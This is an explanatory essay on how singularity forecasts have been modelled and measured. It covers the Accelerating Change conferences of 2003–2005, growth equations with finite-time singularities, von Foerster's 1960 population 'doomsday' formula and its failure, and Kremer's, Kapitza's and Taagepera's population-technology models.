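# Measuring the technological singularity: the models and metrics of the accelerating-change community

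## The Accelerating Change conferences and what they meant by a singularity

Accelerating change is the claim that the rate of technological or evolutionary change rises over time. A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier trends and forecasts stop applying. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg's paper for the 2010 conference on artificial general intelligence, quotes two early statements of the idea. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual task could design better machines,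 and those could design better ones again. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name in a 1993 essay.

Since the 1960s researchers have tried to test such claims with numbers, which requires both a metric and a model. A singularity metric is a measurable quantity, such as the number of people alive or the amount of computing that a dollar buys, whose history people use to judge whether and when a singularity is coming. A singularity model is an equation or mechanism that describes how such a quantity grows. Any predicted date comes from the curve that the model draws through the data, so two people with identical data can arrive at very different dates, or at none.

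### Three meetings at Stanford

The most visible forum for the subject was a series of conferences called Accelerating Change, held at Stanford University in 2003, 2004 and 2005. The Institute for Accelerating Change, a small educational nonprofit from Los Angeles, ran them under its president, John Smart. In its July announcement of the first meeting, the institute quoted Smart as saying that "accelerating change is a fact" and that too few people understood how large a fact it was (Institute for Accelerating Change, 2003). The August press release, which Emerson (2003) circulated by email in *Technological Acceleration*, was more cautiously worded and promised a "rigorous examination of the apparent acceleration" of technology. In February 2005 the group officially became the Acceleration Studies Foundation (2005).

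The first conference, on 12–14 September 2003, had 24 speakers. *The World's First Singularity Conference* (Emerson, 2003) lists among them the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist John Koza and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. The programme also covered measurement. One topic was an evaluation of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", his claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. The innovation scholar Ilkka Tuomi was there to dispute the computing data behind it.

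The second meeting, in November 2004, was about "physical space, virtual space, and interface", which meant mostly networks, online worlds and the ways people work with computers. Afterwards the Acceleration Studies Foundation (2004) counted 42 speakers and 310 participants, about 40 more than the year before. The speakers previewed in SAP's *shai agassi keynote achieving enterprise agility* (2004) included the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, the novelist David Brin, Gordon Bell of Microsoft and Will Wright, the designer of The Sims. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004 Debates* (2004) lists three formal debates, none of them about how to measure acceleration. They concerned surveillance and transparency, real money in virtual economies, and whether smarter interfaces weaken human abilities.

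The third meeting, on 16–18 September 2005, focused on artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification, the use of machines to extend human thinking. KurzweilAI's *Accelerating Change 2005 focuses on AI and IA* (2005) announced 51 speakers and hosts, with keynotes by Kurzweil and Vinge. It also promised early copies of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* to the first 250 attendees. The organisers expected an audience of 350, according to the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Banners and Promo Blurbs* (2005). Esther Dyson, Peter Thiel and the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd were also on the programme.

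### What the organisers defined and what they left open

Each conference had a list of questions. In 2003 Smart asked whether technology was becoming a learning system and which technologies were "self-catalyzing", meaning that they speed up their own development. The 2004 questions were what accelerating change is, what has driven it through history and where it might lead in the 21st century. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) kept most of these and added another: "How do we improve the study of accelerating change?"

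The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004) promised participants three processes, including "Data-guided Analysis", but the programme pages and press releases for the three years name no quantity that the participants agreed to track. The foundation's *Where Will Accelerating Change Take Us in 21C?* (2004) acknowledged that many of the answers and models on offer were "conflicting, controversial and poorly testable, at present".

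The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *What is Accelerating Change?* (2004) describes a special subset of events, in cosmic and human history, that have continually increased both the speed and the efficiency of change. Its chief human example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. If the doubling takes 18 months, 15 years brings ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain in capacity. This metric is usable for chips, but the definitions are much looser for anything broader. The foundation's *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004) asserts that every generation of computers has used fewer resources per standard computation, "however defined", and has become more independent of humans, "again however defined". These qualifications make the claims hard to check, because a critic who finds a counterexample can always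 be told that a different definition was meant.

Smart faced the same difficulty with evidence against acceleration in the summer of 2005, when Jonathan Huebner published a paper arguing that worldwide innovation might be declining. Smart accepted the finding with a reservation, reported in *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Arthur Magazine's repost of a *New Scientist* article on the dispute. He said innovation was moving from humans to automated design, supply and production, where people no longer notice it. "But we're not measuring that very well," he added. Huebner disagreed, and thought it made no difference whether humans or machines were responsible. Smart may have been right about the hidden innovation. But if a falling count of innovations can mean that innovation has become less visible, the count cannot be evidence against acceleration, and someone has to measure the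 hidden innovation before using it as evidence for acceleration.

Smart preferred a physical measure, the density and efficiency with which a system uses space, time, energy and matter. Two decades on, the Acceleration Studies Foundation still says on its archive homepage that science "has yet to validate" the processes it believes drive acceleration. On the same page, the foundation seeks funding for a project on why computing, storage, bandwidth and energy production improve at such different rates.

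The organisers defined the singularity just as broadly. On their 2004 page about the term, they described it as the emergence of greater-than-human computational intelligence, a phase change whose laws nobody can fully understand beforehand, and a moment when technology's self-improvement becomes "effectively instantaneous" from a human point of view. They put it 20 to 140 years away, depending on the theorist, or between 2024 and 2144.

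Vinge (2005) was more exact in his keynote slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, which identified the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect that surpass those of present-day humans. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a place where some regular property breaks down, and from physics, where it means a place where the rules change profoundly. He added that it is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Much of the later argument about singularity dates depends on that point, because some of the equations that people fit to historical data become infinite on a definite day and others never do.

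### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

What separates the two groups is how strongly a quantity feeds its own growth. Sandberg shows this with an equation that the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen had used for the growth of knowledge:

dX/dt = gX^φ

Here X is the metric, dX/dt is its increase per unit of time, and g is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent φ (phi) determines how much extra growth a larger X brings. Doubling X doubles dX/dt when φ = 1 and quadruples it when φ = 2.

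Suppose X starts at 1, time is measured in years and g is 0.02. With φ = 1, the equation is dX/dt = 0.02X and the solution is X = e^(0.02t), which is exponential growth at a steady 2 per cent a year. The doubling time is constant at the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.02, or just under 35 years, so X reaches 2 after about 35 years, 4 after 69 and 8 after 104. X eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite at every date.

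With φ = 2 the equation becomes dX/dt = 0.02X², and its solution is X = 1/(1 − 0.02t). Growth begins at the same 2 per cent a year, but it rises to 4 per cent when X reaches 2 and 16 per cent when X reaches 8. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 50 years, and at year 50 the formula divides by zero. This is called hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the fitted equation gives an infinite value is its finite-time singularity, usually written t*.

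Other exponents fill in the picture. All the rows below start from X = 1 with g = 0.02.

| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | Grows for ever, more and more slowly in percentage terms |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | Exponential, finite at every date |
| 1.5 | 29 years | 21 years | 15 years | Infinite at year 100 |
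| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | Infinite at year 50 |

Any exponent above 1 produces an infinity, but the date depends heavily on the exponent. When X starts at 1, t* equals 1 divided by g(φ − 1), so an exponent of 1.1 puts the singularity at year 500 and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at year 5,000. A modest error in the estimate of φ can therefore move a predicted date by centuries. Early data also do little to distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. In this example, the exponential curve reaches 1.22 after ten years and the hyperbolic curve reaches 1.25, a difference too small to detect in most historical statistics. By year 49 they reach 2.7 and 50.

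Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which is any growth faster than exponential. Some other kinds stay finite at every date. For example, if the doubling time halved every 25 years, instead of with each doubling of X, X would soon become enormous but never infinite. The organisers' standard example, Moore's law with a fixed 18-month doubling time, is only exponential. The number of transistors added each year rises, but the percentage growth rate stays constant.

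Hakenes and Irmen required that a growth model never let knowledge become infinite in finite time or start from zero at a finite date in the past. The first condition excludes exponents above 1. The second excludes exponents below 1, because those curves, run backwards, reach zero (with φ = 0.5 in the example above, a hundred years before the start). Only exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that this requires a highly simplified equation to hold for all time, which nobody asks of other models. The equations of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists read them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. He seems right, and a hyperbolic curve may describe past centuries well. But this limits what a predicted singularity date can mean. If the equation must fail somewhere before t*, then t* is only the latest date for some change of regime, and it does not show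 what that change will be.

The usual candidate for such a change is a ceiling. Growth that uses physical resources cannot stay exponential for ever, even with space travel, because the volume that a civilisation can reach at the speed of light increases only with the cube of time. Knowledge might have a ceiling too, if the universe holds a finite number of useful facts and the remaining ones get harder to find. Sandberg writes this case as the logistic equation:

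dX/dt = r(K − X)X

K is the ceiling and r sets the growth rate. While X is small, K − X is nearly equal to K and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches K, K − X shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The yearly increase is largest when X is half of K, the inflection point where growth on the S-shaped curve turns from speeding up to slowing down.

With a ceiling of 100, a starting value of 1 and an r of 0.0002, the initial growth rate is almost the same 2 per cent as before. After 50 years the logistic curve is at 2.67 and the pure exponential at 2.72. After 100 years they are at 6.9 and 7.4, so for the first century a process that will level off looks very much like exponential growth. The inflection comes only around year 230, when X is 50 and the exponential has already reached about 100.

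The choice of metric can also change the shape of the curve, even when the history is the same. In 2005, while considering how the singularity might fail to happen, Vinge raised the possibility that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubled every 18 months, software would then improve by the same fixed amount every 18 months. Counting transistors would show exponential growth, while measuring what programs could do would show linear growth. Vinge also listed signs of this failure, including the collapse of large software projects and hardware demand that falls behind Moore's law.

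### Nine meanings, and which of them growth data can test

By 2010 the word "singularity" had what Sandberg called "an unfortunately large number of meanings". He sorted them into nine, lettered A to I. The names in the table are proponents he lists, and the last column shows how far a historical growth series could settle each claim.

| Meaning | What it asserts | Proponents | Can growth data test it? |
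|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | Yes |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist | In part: data show the speed, not its cause |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good; Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | Probably not |
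| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates intelligence greater than human | The Singularity Institute, a research group | No |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge | Probably not |
| F. Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace the old | The cyberneticists Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen | In part: data can show a break in the trend |
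| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | The physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West | In part: data can show the run-up |
| H. Inflection point | Growth is logistic, and the singularity is the moment it starts to slow | Theodore Modis, physicist and forecaster | Yes, most clearly after the event |
| I. Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any | Only the approach to it |

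The organisers' 2004 description of the singularity combines at least four of these meanings: superintelligence, self-improvement, a phase transition and a horizon beyond which nobody can see. Such mixtures were common. Vinge's 1993 essay also combined several meanings, and Sandberg warns that writers conflate things that might well happen in parallel but don't have to.

The "probably not" entries for C and E are Sandberg's own verdict. The historical studies he reviews are relevant to the other meanings, though he connects none of them with D. He also groups the nine meanings into three main families: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Historical growth data are relevant only to the first family, so they leave a larger gap than the count of meanings suggests.

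His reason is that a fit to past data presupposes a large-scale process that is already under way. Population growth and economic growth are such processes, and they show up in every century's figures. An intelligence explosion would start only once machines had become good enough at designing machines. Until then the feedback loop is missing or too weak to show, so one would expect steady 2 per cent growth whether an explosion was about to happen or never would. Vinge's 2005 talk described an extreme version, the "hard takeoff", in which the whole transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning, so no series of annual figures could rule it out.

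Superintelligence does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", after a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If humans are at 100 on some scale and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines pass the humans after 45 years without their progress ever accelerating. The overtaking might still seem sudden to observers, since people are much better at telling apart levels of ability near their own than levels far below it.

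Growth curves can't test for a prediction horizon, because it is a claim about what people can know in advance. World output could rise smoothly through a period that no earlier forecaster could have described. Failed forecasts would also prove little, since experts are usually poor at long-range forecasting even without a singularity, as Sandberg remarks.

He did think other observations could count. His firmest result from the models was that even slightly increasing returns, where each gain makes the next one larger, can produce radical growth, so he suggested looking directly for such feedback loops. He also suggested watching progress towards artificial intelligence and brain emulation, since cheap copying of skilled minds would make very fast growth likely. Both suggestions concern accelerating change. He found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur,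 and thought this might be the most important gap in the field and the hardest to fill.

Even where growth data do apply, fitting a curve to them requires care. Lists of historical turning points are short, people remember recent events better than remote ones, and a researcher can unknowingly pick the points that suit an expectation. The choice of equation can be biased in the same way, because someone who already believes in a particular kind of singularity is more likely to try a curve that has one. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, called the usefulness of attempts to date a singularity from data "debatable". He had more confidence in population figures, which leave less room for biased selection, though births and deaths have biological limits and follow technology only indirectly.

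## World population and the doomsday equation of 1960

In November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) published a short paper, *Doomsday*, in the journal *Science*. They calculated that the number of people on Earth would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, though Heinz von Foerster was a physicist by training. According to MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, newspapers and magazines around the world covered the story. The model is unusually complete for a singularity model because it had a mechanism, a fitted equation and a date with a margin of error, and that date has now passed.

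### The argument from coalitions

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. If N is the number of individuals and a is their "productivity", the birth rate minus the death rate, then dN/dt = aN. When animals compete for food, or when predators find them more easily in a crowd, a falls as N rises. If a falls linearly with N, the population follows a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

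Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that humans do the opposite, because humans can talk to one another. Creatures that communicate poorly are rivals in something close to a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss. Creatures that communicate well can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition is more versatile, so it should be better at removing hazards and raising living standards. The authors therefore let productivity rise with numbers:

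a = a₀N^(1/k)

Substituting this into dN/dt = aN gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), which has the same form as Hakenes and Irmen's equation for knowledge, with φ = 1 + 1/k. For any positive k the exponent is above 1, so the solution has a finite-time singularity:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

K combines the other constants, and t₀ is the date the authors called "doomsday". The infinity follows from the assumption about coalitions, without any data. Data can only show how well the curve fits and where t₀ falls.

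### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

A search of encyclopaedias, almanacs and population studies produced 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The authors dropped any that seemed merely to repeat another source, and left 1958 itself out of the calculation. They then chose the constants by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

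- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, φ is 2.01 and the curve is almost a pure hyperbola, on which the population doubles in about half the time left before doomsday. The doubling time on the curve was some 34 years in 1960. It fell to about five years by 2016 and about six months by the end of 2025, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

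The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the data could not support a particular day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and the choice "was a joke." Cohen also pointed to the margin of error, which stretches from spring 2021 to spring 2032.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot were less modest about their method. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They said they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their own last observation. That is true in calendar time, but it understates the extrapolation. By their formula, the world's population doubled fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, and would double infinitely many times in the next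 69 years. They also ran the formula backwards for fun, which put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### How the equation failed

The table compares the formula with the population figures. The 1960 figure comes from the United Nations and is reprinted in the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) gives the 1990 and 2000 figures, which are averages of several published series, including the United Nations'. Its 2020 figure averages projections available in 2010. The last figure is from United Nations data and appears in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

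| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) | Formula compared with population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | 5% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.02 | 14% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.70 | 3.5 times too high |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 | about 240 times too high |

For three decades the formula fit well, and if anything it predicted too few people. MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway to doomsday. Growth rates give an earlier date. In the 1960s the formula implied average growth of 1.6 per cent a year, while Kremer's table has 2.0 per cent. In the 1970s both were 1.9 per cent. In the 1980s the formula implied 2.4 per cent, but actual growth was 1.8 per cent. The acceleration had therefore stopped by the 1970s, but the population took another twenty years to fall behind the formula because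 it had started ahead. In 1990 the population total alone would still have suggested that the formula was accurate.

The immediate cause of the slowdown was a fall in the birth rate. MacEachern's essay *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half that of 1960. War and famine contributed little to the slowdown. Kremer, writing when it was still recent, attributed it to higher incomes, while Cohen attributed it to people choosing to have fewer children.

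The doomsday date also had a problem unrelated to events after 1960. Taagepera fitted the same kind of curve to only the years 400 to 1900 and got a k of 0.70 and a singularity in 1980. His curve stays within 5 per cent of the population estimates for those fifteen centuries, outside a few episodes such as the Black Death, but it gives 4.2 billion people for 1960, when there were 3.0 billion. On this reading, growth had already dropped below its old trend in the first half of the twentieth century, and the 1960 equation gave a later doomsday because it was fitted to data that included those slower years.

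The two dates are 47 years apart, more than eight times the published margin of error. A least-squares margin covers only the scatter of the points around one chosen curve, not the choice of period or errors in the population estimates. Those errors may be large. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives 95 million people, while Kremer's table has 170 million and Taagepera's average is 214 million.

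### A forecast or a warning

Hardly anyone now thinks that von Foerster and his colleagues expected the population to become infinite. Kremer wrote that they drew their conclusion "presumably in jest", and MacEachern told Gibbs that he doubts they believed it. The disagreement is over whether to count the paper as a failed prediction.

Javier Birchenall reflected on the 1960 paper in *Science* in 2026, in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credited the paper with modelling innovation and early successes, then described its ultimate failure. Rocha thinks this misses the joke. Von Foerster supported Rocha early in Rocha's career, and the two discussed the paper. Rocha recalls that it was meant to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to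 press people to act on population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it.

The text supports much of this. The subtitle makes the infinity conditional on growth continuing as before, and on the last page the authors call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They estimated that in 1960 this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family. But they thought such a mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, which is hard to reconcile with Rocha's suggestion that they expected limits of some kind to produce one. They also do not seem to distrust extrapolation. They argue that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. They conclude that our descendants will not starve but "will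 be squeezed to death".

Cohen complained that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families. This is a fair criticism of the equation, which has no term for that choice. It is a little unfair to the paper, which discusses smaller families at some length, though as something governments might bring about with laws and heavy taxes. The birth rate has since fallen by about as much as the authors asked for.

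The paper seems best read as a warning in the form of a conditional forecast, with a date chosen as a joke. The warning may have been reasonable, but the equation still fails as a singularity model because the condition it depended on, ever faster growth, stopped holding within about a decade.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The coalition argument barely explains how a larger population produces faster growth. Kremer, who noted that von Foerster and his colleagues "were electrical engineers, not economists", supplied an economic mechanism in 1993 by combining two older ideas. Malthus argued that the available technology limits how many people the land can feed. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. An invention takes the same resources to create however many people use it, so twice as many inventors produce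 twice as many ideas, and everybody can use all of them.

Let A be the level of technology, p the population and Y total output. With the amount of land fixed and set equal to 1,

Y = Ap^α

where α lies between 0 and 1. Because of this exponent, twice as many workers on the same land produce less than twice as much. Output per person is y = Ap^(α − 1), which falls as the population grows. Kremer assumes that people multiply whenever y is above some level ȳ, at which births and deaths balance, and die back whenever it is below. In the simple version this adjustment is instantaneous, so y always equals ȳ and

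p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent 1/(1 − α) is 3, and a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people. For small changes, 1 per cent more technology means 3 per cent more people. In general,

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1 − α)

The second idea enters through the growth of technology. If each person has the same chance of inventing something whatever the size of the population, and each invention raises A by a given percentage, then

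growth rate of A = gp

where g is research output per person. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of p = [g/(1 − α)] × p

and hence dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)]p². This is hyperbolic growth with φ = 2, practically the value that the 1960 paper had found by fitting. Kremer's route to it also makes the assumptions visible. Every gain in technology must turn into more people, with nothing left over to make anyone richer.

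### Testing growth against size

A simple plot of the growth rate of world population against its size can test the prediction. The points should lie on a straight line through zero. If technology advanced independently of population, the line would be flat.

Kremer used 37 periods from one million BC to 1990, with population figures from Edward Deevey for remote prehistory, from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for 10,000 BC to 1900, and mostly from the United Nations after that. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth 0.524 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.026. The intercept was almost exactly zero, and R² was 0.92. Kremer did not calculate a singularity date, but his coefficient implies one. Starting from the 1960 population, the solution to dp/dt = 0.00524p² (with p in billions) becomes infinite in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

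An R² of 0.92 overstates how well the model describes most of history, because a few twentieth-century points, with far larger populations and far faster growth than the rest, dominate the regression. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, since fluctuations average out over them, R² fell to 0.62 but the slope hardly changed, at 0.504. He also found a positive slope using three other sets of population estimates and separate figures for Europe, China and India.

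The estimates are less independent than their number suggests. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that Angus Maddison, whose historical statistics economists use widely, had filled gaps in his data with figures from McEvedy and Jones and had relied heavily on them for everything before 1500. Taagepera's average includes both series. Kremer considered whether historians' own theories had influenced the figures. He argued that McEvedy and Jones seemed to assume that population rose after each great invention and then levelled off, which would, if anything, count against his model.

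Kremer's table suggests that the industrial revolution does not explain the whole pattern, because population growth was speeding up long before it. Growth was below 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. The figures for the earliest period could be wrong by a large factor and still be tiny.

A harder objection is that technology might have accelerated independently of population and driven population growth. To reproduce the population record without any effect from the number of people, existing technology would have to speed up further progress so much that each doubling of its level multiplied its growth rate by eight. Kremer thought technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, and its growth rate had plainly not risen eightfold.

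Kremer's other answer was a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised the seas and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If larger populations produce more inventions, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have been ahead when contact resumed around 1500. The last column shows the population densities the model predicts when he sets its one free constant to match the Old World.

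| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | no figure |

The five regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australia had boomerangs and polished stone tools, which Tasmania lacked. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

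That is suggestive, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size, including the quality of the land. The model also fits the numbers less well than the ranking. It puts the Americas at less than a sixth of their estimated density, and it needs a constant about six times the slope Kremer had found in the world data. He acknowledged both discrepancies and suggested, among other causes, that the simple equation for invention might be wrong. The evidence for the exact exponent of 2, on which any singularity date depends, is much weaker than the evidence that more people produced more technology over the long run.

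### Ways to remove the infinity

Kremer removed the infinity by dropping the assumption that population adjusts immediately. People can have only so many children, so at some point technology improves faster than the population can grow, and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, this rise speeds up population growth because fewer people die, but at high incomes it slows growth because parents' time becomes more valuable, schooling lasts longer and families get smaller. This is the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. In the full model, the transition happens without any shortage of food or space, and the process that accelerated population growth also ends the acceleration.

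The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza put the transition straight into the growth curve. On a pure hyperbola the yearly increase in population is C/(D − t)², with D the singularity date and C a constant. Kapitza's equation, which Taagepera lists among the earlier proposals, adds a constant to the denominator:

dP/dt = C/[(D − t)² + c²]

Long before D, the extra c² is negligible and growth is hyperbolic. The yearly increase peaks at C/c² at D, then falls symmetrically. The population levels off at πC/c, reaching half that level at D. For round values of C = 180 billion and c = 45 years, the peak increase is 89 million people a year and the population levels off at 12.6 billion. Kapitza connected c with the length of a human life, since a population can't keep doubling in less time than people take to grow up and have children. The older equation's finite-time singularity becomes the midpoint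 of a transition that takes about a century.

Taagepera looked for the limit to growth in resources rather than in the human life cycle. His 1979 model, which Sandberg reviews, links population and technology to a stock of non-renewable resources. If the resources run short first, population levels off and probably declines. If recycling spreads in time, hyperbolic growth continues for a while. If the population becomes very large while resources last, growth turns doubly exponential, meaning that the exponential rate itself rises exponentially. Population never reaches infinity in the model, but growth can switch quite suddenly between these modes.

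His 2014 paper has a loop of three: more people develop technology faster, better technology raises the Earth's carrying capacity (the number of people that it can support), and population grows towards that capacity. An ultimate limit of land holds the capacity down. Since he could not solve these equations directly, he approximated them with a formula that could be fitted to data:

P = 3.83 billion/[ln(1.28 + e^((1980 − t)/22.9))]^0.70

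Centuries before 1980, the exponential term is so large that the 1.28 hardly matters. The logarithm is then effectively (1980 − t)/22.9, and the formula reduces to the hyperbolic curve for 400 to 1900. Long after 1980, the exponential term approaches zero, the logarithm approaches ln 1.28, and population levels off at 10.2 billion. For October 2026 the formula gives 8.1 billion, within 3 per cent of the actual 8.3 billion. That is a good result, although Taagepera had five adjustable constants and already knew about the slowdown. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, a review of such models, also notes that nobody can measure carrying capacity directly.

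A longer record makes a ceiling on population more plausible. Taagepera's formula fails before about AD 400 because population had already surged once and then stood still for four centuries. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Two Phases in World Population Growth*, divide the last 5,000 years into two phases. Each began with faster-than-exponential growth, driven by the interaction of people and technology, and stopped when population reached carrying capacity. A hyperbola fitted during the first phase would have predicted an infinite population in antiquity.

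### Population as a measure of technology

In Kremer's simple model, population is an excellent measure of technology because one is a fixed power of the other. This holds only while incomes stay at the level where births and deaths balance. Once people take part of the gains from technology as higher incomes, population does not reflect that part, which is nearly all of the gains in a rich country whose population has stopped growing. Population can also be misleading in earlier periods. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people but presumably did not destroy a third of Europe's knowledge. Population also does not work for comparing the technology of places in contact with one another. Kremer remarks that Belgium is richer than Zaire, despite having fewer people, because it can use what others have invented.

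The equations themselves don't pin technology down either. The anthropologist Andrey Korotayev's version, as Sandberg gives it, has population N growing towards a capacity set by technology T, and technology growing with both:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

If population stays close to its capacity bT, the two grow at the same percentage rate, which by the second equation is cN. Then dN/dt is about cN², so growth is again hyperbolic, but T no longer appears in the result. Taagepera notes the same thing in his own equations and considers it an advantage, because nobody then has to measure technology. He adds that replacing T with any power of T leaves the exponent of the population curve unchanged. This is a serious weakness in a singularity metric, because a perfect fit to the population figures would be equally compatible with one history of technology and with another in which every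 growth factor was squared.

The end of hyperbolic population growth does not determine the course of technology. Francis Heylighen argues that the slowdown since the 1970s fits Korotayev's scheme if parents now have fewer children and invest more in each, so that technology keeps accelerating with fewer additional people. In Kremer's full model, a population that levels off still produces steady exponential progress if people's inventiveness rises in proportion to existing knowledge. If it rises less than proportionally, as the economist Charles Jones thought more plausible, progress slows towards zero once population growth stops. The rate of progress rises without limit only if inventiveness rises in full proportion to knowledge and the population keeps growing even at very high incomes.

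## World economic output: one accelerating curve or a series of steps

World output is the inflation-adjusted value of everything people produce in a year. It is a broader singularity metric than population because it also includes technological gains that raise incomes. In 1990 prices, it doubled from $37 trillion in 2000 to $74 trillion in 2019, while population grew by a quarter.

World economic output has grown far faster in the last two centuries than in the ten thousand years before them, but researchers disagree about the shape of the increase. Some think growth has accelerated all along as the economy got bigger, which makes the curve hyperbolic. Others think history consists of a few long stretches of exponential growth, with a jump in the growth rate between stretches, which leaves open whether another jump is coming.

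### Output before there were statistics

Nobody measured world output in antiquity, so economists have to infer it. The economic historian Brad De Long built the first series reaching back a million years. In a 1998 paper, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), he multiplied Kremer's population figures by "largely-Malthusian" estimates of income per person. Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability of long-term changes in the growth rate* that De Long based those estimates on the period between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. In that period, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and De Long applied the same relation to all earlier periods. He therefore calculated ancient output from population and its growth rate.

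David Roodman, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), objects that the relation comes from an era when incomes were rising above subsistence, so it may be of little use for the millennia when they were stuck there. De Long's method shows income rising by 22 per cent between the years 1 and 1000, while Angus Maddison's estimates show it falling by 3 per cent.

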